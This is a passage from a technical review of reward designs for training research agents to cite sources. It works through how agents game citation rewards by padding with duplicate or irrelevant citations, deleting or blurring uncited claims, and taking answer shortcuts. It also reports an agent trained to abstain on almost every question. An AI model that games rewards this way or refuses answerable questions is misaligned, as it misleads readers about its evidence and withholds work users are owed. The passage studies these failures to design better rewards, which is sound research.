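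Some recent systems penalize narrower forms of redundancy. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write peer reviews and replies to them, subtracts 0.6 for duplicated entries in the reference list and 0.3 for identifiers that are out of order. The duplication penalty would not apply to two different papers that support the same sentence, or to an irrelevant paper listed once.

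### Caps, budgets and density targets

A budget caps the number of citations, which limits the total amount of padding but doesn't discourage a bad citation until the agent reaches the cap. If the ten-sentence answer has seven citations and the cap is ten, the agent can still add three weak guesses under a recall reward. If the cap is seven, a new citation has to replace an old one, so the agent gives up whatever the old one added to the reward.

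Length caps work the same way. In the SelfCite selection experiments, a cap kept citations shorter even though the reward had no length penalty. How the system enforces a cap also matters. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than their token limit allowed, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% as readable answers disappeared. They can't yet tell whether the limit cut off the final line or the model learned not to commit to an answer. Lowering the reward for long answers, or excluding them from selection, limits length without cutting off the text.

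A reward that sets a target for citations per sentence could penalize both sparse citing and padding. *RWGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing the related-work sections of research papers, compares the number of citations per sentence with that in human writing. It also measures the share of cited papers that are cited only once, since a low share can mean that the text relies on a few sources. *RWGBench* uses both measures for evaluation, not training.

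A reward based on a target citation density would be easy to satisfy with bad citations. Human authors in *DeepScholar-Bench* averaged about one citation per sentence, and the ten-sentence answer has 0.7. If the target were one, adding an irrelevant citation to each of the three uncited sentences would meet it. A developer would still need to check separately whether the citations support the sentences.

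### Counting a smallest sufficient set

Another option is to find the smallest group of a sentence's citations that fully supports it, and count only that many as correct. If two sources each support the whole sentence, one is enough, so precision for that sentence is 1/2. The removal rule gives 0/2, and ALCE's rule gives 2/2.

The new rule also handles partial support better than ALCE's. In the cycling example, the smallest sufficient set contains the cholesterol source and one of the two cardiovascular health sources, so precision is 2/3, compared with 1/3 under ALCE's rule.

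In the ten-sentence answer, adding a duplicate citation lowers F1 by 0.046 under this rule, compared with 0.099 under the removal rule. Adding an irrelevant citation also lowers F1 by 0.046 under this rule. The rule doesn't change the incentive to drop claims, since it affects only how the agent's citations count.

The main computational burden is the number of judge calls. With m citations on a sentence, an exhaustive search may have to test all 2^m − 1 non-empty combinations. ALCE needs at most 2m + 1 tests: one on all the sources together, one on each source alone, and one with each source removed.

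| Citations on the sentence | ALCE, at most | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,023 |

With two citations, some of ALCE's tests are identical, so it needs only three distinct calls. The search takes few calls for most sentences, because it can start with single sources and stop at the first combination that passes. A system could also try removing sources one at a time, dropping each one the sentence doesn't need. This takes only m + 1 calls but may miss the smallest set. Suppose source A supports a whole sentence, and B and C each support a different half. If the system removes A first, it ends up with B and C, even though A alone would be enough.

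More calls to the judge also create more chances for error. Suppose a sentence needs two sources together, and the judge wrongly accepts each one alone 18% of the time, the rate at which ALCE's judge accepts insufficiently supported sentences. If the errors are independent, the judge will accept at least one source alone 33% of the time, and the rule would then penalize a citation the sentence needs. No published training run appears to have used this rule as a reward, so its practical effect is unknown.

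### Deciding which claims need a source

Judging separately which claims need a citation discourages useless citations on transitions and summaries. But in the version that Shao and colleagues use, adding sentences judged not to need a citation can raise the score. Leaving those sentences out of the count would remove that incentive.

If one of the three uncited sentences in the example is exempt and the system leaves it out of the recall calculation, recall rises from 7/10 to 7/9 and F1 from 0.824 to 0.875. The agent then has no reason to cite or delete that sentence, but it still gains by deleting the other two.

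The agent can still gain by making a claim vague. If all three uncited sentences originally need sources, rewriting one as a remark that needs none raises F1 by 0.051, as much as deleting it. The judgment also does not discourage duplicate citations on claims that need a source.

### Listing the required content in advance

A coverage term protects the claims on its list from deletion, as long as the developer finalizes the list before the agent writes the answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines such a list with a penalty for redundant citations. The paper's agent answers multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, and learns when to say it lacks enough information.

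For each question, the system has a list of the separate facts needed to reach the answer. A judge measures coverage as the share of these facts found in the documents the agent cites. The researchers note that rewarding coverage alone would encourage the agent to cite every document it retrieved, which they call "citation hacking". The judge therefore also estimates the share of citations that are irrelevant or repeat a fact from another citation. The penalty is 0 if there are no such citations, 0.25 if their share is below a quarter, 0.5 if it is from a quarter to a half, and 1 if it is above a half.

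In the ten-sentence answer, one duplicate among eight citations brings the penalty to 0.25. A second duplicate doesn't change the penalty, because two of nine is still below a quarter, but a third raises it to 0.5. The penalty is the same for a useful second source as for an irrelevant one.

The reward combines outcome, coverage and redundancy, with weights of 2, 3 and −1. Before adding them, the system expresses each part in standard deviations from the average of a group of 16 answers, so the penalty for redundancy depends on the rest of the group. If one answer has a redundancy problem and the other 15 have none, its redundancy score is nearly four standard deviations above average, whether the problem is minor or severe. The resulting penalty is nearly 4. If half the answers are correct and all have equal coverage, a correct answer gains only 2 for its outcome, so training would discourage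 it because of one redundant citation. If all 16 answers are equally redundant, the penalty has no effect.

The coverage term depends on the cited documents, not the answer's text, so an agent could leave out a claim and still get credit by citing a document that contains it. This matters little when the answer is a few words long, but a report needs a term that checks whether the text states the required facts. The paper's experiments vary the reward for abstaining and don't test the citation terms separately.

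### CaRR's chain of evidence

Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) are a more thorough version of coverage. Zhang, Lv and colleagues developed them in *Chaining the Evidence* for search agents that answer hard questions with a short final answer. The paper appeared in January 2026 and at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July.

An agent rewarded only for the right answer may take shortcuts. One training question gives clues about a city, including its hospital, stone buildings and bus depot, then asks who took over a nearby scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on outcomes skipped most of the clues and couldn't identify the city, and its reasoning suggested Ottawa. It still gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. The agent trained with CaRR identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited pages for the intermediate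 clues.

Before training, a language model splits each question into rubrics, which are single facts with placeholders for the people, places or organizations the agent has to find. The final answer has its own placeholder. The judge then checks each rubric in three steps:

1. The agent's final response must name everything that the rubric's placeholders stand for.
2. The web pages cited in the response must fully support the completed statement.
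3. A chain of supported rubrics must connect the statement to the agent's final answer. Two rubrics connect if they share a named person, place or other entity.

The reward is the share of the question's rubrics that pass, so a citation raises it only by helping a rubric pass. Suppose the agent picks the wrong city and cites a page showing that this city was once a capital. The page supports the rubric about a former capital, but no other supported fact links that city to the scenic road. The rubric therefore fails the third step, and the citation adds nothing to the reward.

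CaRR does not directly penalize extra citations. It pools all the cited pages before checking support, so duplicates and irrelevant pages leave the reward unchanged unless they cause the judge to make an error. The system reads at most 20 cited addresses, a limit that Zhang, Lv and colleagues added to prevent agents from citing huge numbers of pages. Because the pages are pooled, the reward also doesn't depend on whether a citation is next to the claim it supports.

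Suppose the ten-sentence answer has one rubric per sentence and all the facts connect. Its CaRR score is 0.7. Finding a good source for an uncited sentence raises the score to 0.8, and deleting the sentence leaves it at 0.7. The fixed list of rubrics removes the gain from deletion, but deletion doesn't lower the score either, because a fact without cited support already earns nothing. The coverage term of Huang and colleagues would penalize the deletion, because it rewards required facts whether or not they have a source.

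### Rewarding evidence only when the answer is right

Zhang, Lv and colleagues combine CaRR with the outcome reward in a version of GRPO called C-GRPO:

reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (rubric share / highest rubric share in the group)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it passes most of its rubrics. A correct answer gets between 0.7 and 1. For example, a correct answer that passes three of ten rubrics gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, if the best attempt in its group passes six.

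The researchers trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions. At the larger context limit used in testing, C-GRPO raised average accuracy on four search benchmarks over ordinary GRPO by 8.0 points for the small agent and 6.0 for the large one. The table shows the small agent's accuracy when the researchers changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
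|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric weight 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
| Rubric weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| Rubric weight 0.3 (main version) | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
| Rubric weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 | 32.4 |
| No check that entities are named | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 34.3 |
| No connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 31.9 |
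| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 27.1 |

Removing the connection check lowered the average score by 4.7 points. Zhang, Lv and colleagues say that the agent learned to find entities that matched isolated rubrics but were unrelated to its answer. Giving the rubric reward to wrong answers lowered the score more, and the agent did worse than with ordinary GRPO. When a group contains few correct answers, a wrong one with many supported rubrics can score above the group's average, and training then reinforces it.

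These results measure answer accuracy. None of the ablations removes the requirement for cited support, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from citations. The researchers did count the large agent's citations on a subset of BrowseComp, where questions had an average of 10.1 rubrics.

| Training | Pages cited | Rubrics supported | Rubrics supported and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
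| SFT and GRPO | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| SFT and C-GRPO | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The C-GRPO agent cited more pages than it did after SFT, but the number of connected rubrics per cited page also rose slightly, from about 1.18 to 1.21. This is some evidence against heavy padding, even without a penalty for extra citations. The agent cited 4.3 pages per answer, far below the limit of 20, so the limit probably had little effect by the end of training. The judge seems fairly reliable. In a manual review of ten trajectories, its judgments were correct for 95.1% of the 164 rubrics.

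The method doesn't transfer directly to reports. A report on the causes of inflation has no single correct answer that could be used to decide whether the rubric reward applies, and no single entity that every fact must connect to. Open-ended questions also leave many requirements unstated, so a model can't derive a complete list of rubrics by splitting up the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues acknowledge this last problem but argue that short-answer questions are still good training for report writing. Their large agent scored 41.99 overall on *DeepResearch Bench*, compared with 39.30 for ordinary GRPO, though that score rates the quality of the report and doesn't measure its citations.

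A developer could replace the requirement of a correct answer with a coverage threshold, such as eight of ten required facts, but a single judging error near the threshold could decide most of the reward. Multiplying the citation reward by coverage would avoid the sharp cutoff. If the reward were coverage × (0.7 + 0.3 × F1) and each sentence in the example stated one required fact, deleting an uncited sentence would lower the reward by 0.081, while citing a good source for it would raise the reward by 0.020. This formula is only an illustration, and training might expose other problems.

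### Rewards for selecting and using evidence

ARENA, introduced by Ren, Xu and colleagues in *Effective and Transparent RAG* (May 2025), rewards an agent for selecting the right evidence. The model receives 10 to 20 paragraphs, lists the relevant ones, explains its reasoning and gives a short answer. It earns one point for the correct format and one for an exactly correct answer. Its list of paragraphs earns 1 if it exactly matches the known relevant paragraphs, 0.5 if it partially matches and 0 if none match. The reward is the sum of these scores, plus a bonus of 10 if all three are 1.

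Because of the bonus, one wrong citation sharply reduces the reward. A perfect response earns 13 points, while the same response with one extra paragraph cited earns 2.5. Further wrong citations don't reduce the reward any more, so a model that cites every paragraph still earns 2.5. If the answer is correct and only one paragraph is in doubt, the model should cite it when it has more than a 50% chance of being on the known list. A useful second source that isn't on the list counts as an error.

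ARENA also doesn't check whether the explanation follows from the evidence. In one published example, the model lists two relevant paragraphs and correctly answers that a Kansas official was a Republican. One of the paragraphs calls him a Republican mayor, but the model instead infers his party from his appointment by a Democratic governor, which doesn't show that he was a Republican.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ARENA got 62.8% of HotpotQA answers exactly right, compared with 53.4% for GRPO with only format and accuracy rewards. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figures were 66.0% and 62.0%, and on MuSiQue, 40.0% and 33.2%. ARENA also used a different output format and a more stable drift penalty. The published ablation restores the original drift penalty but never removes the evidence reward alone, so that reward's contribution is unclear.

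Proof-of-Use, from October 2025, targets citations that are only decorative. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, require the agent to say after each search whether the results were helpful and to cite the ones it will use. The reward averages three parts:

- The citation part is 1 for a step with a readable format, valid identifiers and a consistent verdict, and −1 otherwise. An agent that calls the results unhelpful may not cite any of them.
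- The sensitivity part changes the evidence and measures whether the agent's verdict changes. If the agent said the results were helpful, the system replaces the cited text with unrelated text, and the reward is the drop in the probability of a "yes". If the agent said they were unhelpful, the system inserts a plausible snippet and rewards a rise.
- The answer part combines support from the cited evidence with correctness. The weight shifts toward correctness as the agent gets more answers right.

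For example, if the probability of "yes" drops from 0.9 to 0.2 after the cited text changes, the sensitivity part is 0.7. An agent that ignores the text gets 0. This tests dependence better than checking identifiers does, but it measures the verdict on the search results, not the final answer. An agent could learn to recognize unrelated text without using the original evidence in its reasoning.

No part of the reward penalizes extra citations. The system replaces all the cited text together, so adding an irrelevant document need not change the result. If two documents contain the same fact and the agent cites only one, the other remains and may keep the probability of "yes" high. Like SelfCite's reward, this one can therefore favor citing every copy.

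On seven sets of questions, the Proof-of-Use agent scored 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points higher in accuracy, as graded by a model, than a baseline agent with the same search tools. The baseline was trained with rewards for format and correctness. Proof-of-Use also started its training with examples written by GPT-5, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. When Ma and colleagues removed the reward for support from the cited evidence, training became unstable and often collapsed. They don't report whether the agent cited more or fewer sources per claim.

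### How the designs compare

The table shows how each change to the ten-sentence answer affects the reward. The coverage term has a weight of 1 and a list of ten facts, one in each sentence. The scaled charge uses a t of 0.4. The CaRR row shows only the rubric share.

| Design | Add a duplicate | Add an irrelevant citation | Find a good source for an uncited sentence | Delete an uncited sentence |
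|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | −0.046 | +0.065 | +0.051 |
| F-beta with a beta of 0.5 | 0 | −0.088 | +0.031 | +0.025 |
| F-beta with a beta of 2 | 0 | −0.016 | +0.089 | +0.069 |
| Recall with a scaled charge | −0.040 | −0.040 | +0.060 | +0.047 |
| F1 with smallest sufficient sets | −0.046 | −0.046 | +0.065 | +0.051 |
| F1 with one uncited sentence exempt | 0 | −0.051 | +0.066 | +0.058 |
| F1 plus a coverage term | 0 | −0.046 | +0.065 | −0.049 |
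| CaRR | 0 | 0 | +0.100 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient sets plus a coverage term | −0.046 | −0.046 | +0.065 | −0.049 |

In these examples, changing how citations are counted never makes deleting a sentence lower the reward. A coverage term does, but it has no effect on duplicates. Using both penalizes all three unwanted changes, at least when every sentence contains a required fact. Deleting a sentence that contains no required fact would still raise the reward.

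### Objections to penalties

The strongest reason not to penalize duplicates is that some of them provide useful corroboration. Suppose each of two sources has a 10% chance of being wrong about a claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. If one source copied the other, citing both adds almost nothing, but a penalty for duplicates would be the same in both cases.

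One option is to allow a second source without penalty on claims where readers are likely to want it, such as medical advice or disputed figures. The developer would have to define these claims in advance, or the agent could raise its reward by making ordinary claims sound disputed. Another option is to reward independent sources explicitly, but the judge would then have to trace where each source got its information.

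A third option is to penalize only irrelevant citations, as ALCE's rule does, because they waste more of a reader's time than duplicates do. A limit of two citations per claim would still prevent long strings of duplicates, although it would be too strict for claims that need three sources. For most reports, this approach seems safer than penalizing every duplicate, because that penalty can remove evidence that readers value and mostly just reduces clutter.

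Human annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE's judge flagged as irrelevant, so a penalty based on such judgments will sometimes fall on good citations. A flat penalty per citation doesn't depend on relevance judgments, but it also penalizes every good citation. Keeping either penalty small limits this harm.

A penalty can also push an agent into an extreme habit early in training, when most of its attempts fail. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained an agent without prior examples, and a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led it to decline to answer 99.9% of questions. GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, so a single abstention among failed answers gets a strong positive signal, however small its reward.

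Citation penalties could have the same effect, since an agent whose citations usually fail can avoid the penalty by not citing. In the abstention experiments, the agent declined only 23.9% of questions after fine-tuning on 5,000 successful examples, even with a reward of 0.20 for abstaining. This suggests that a developer could first train the agent to cite competently, then introduce the penalty gradually and check whether the number of supported claims falls.
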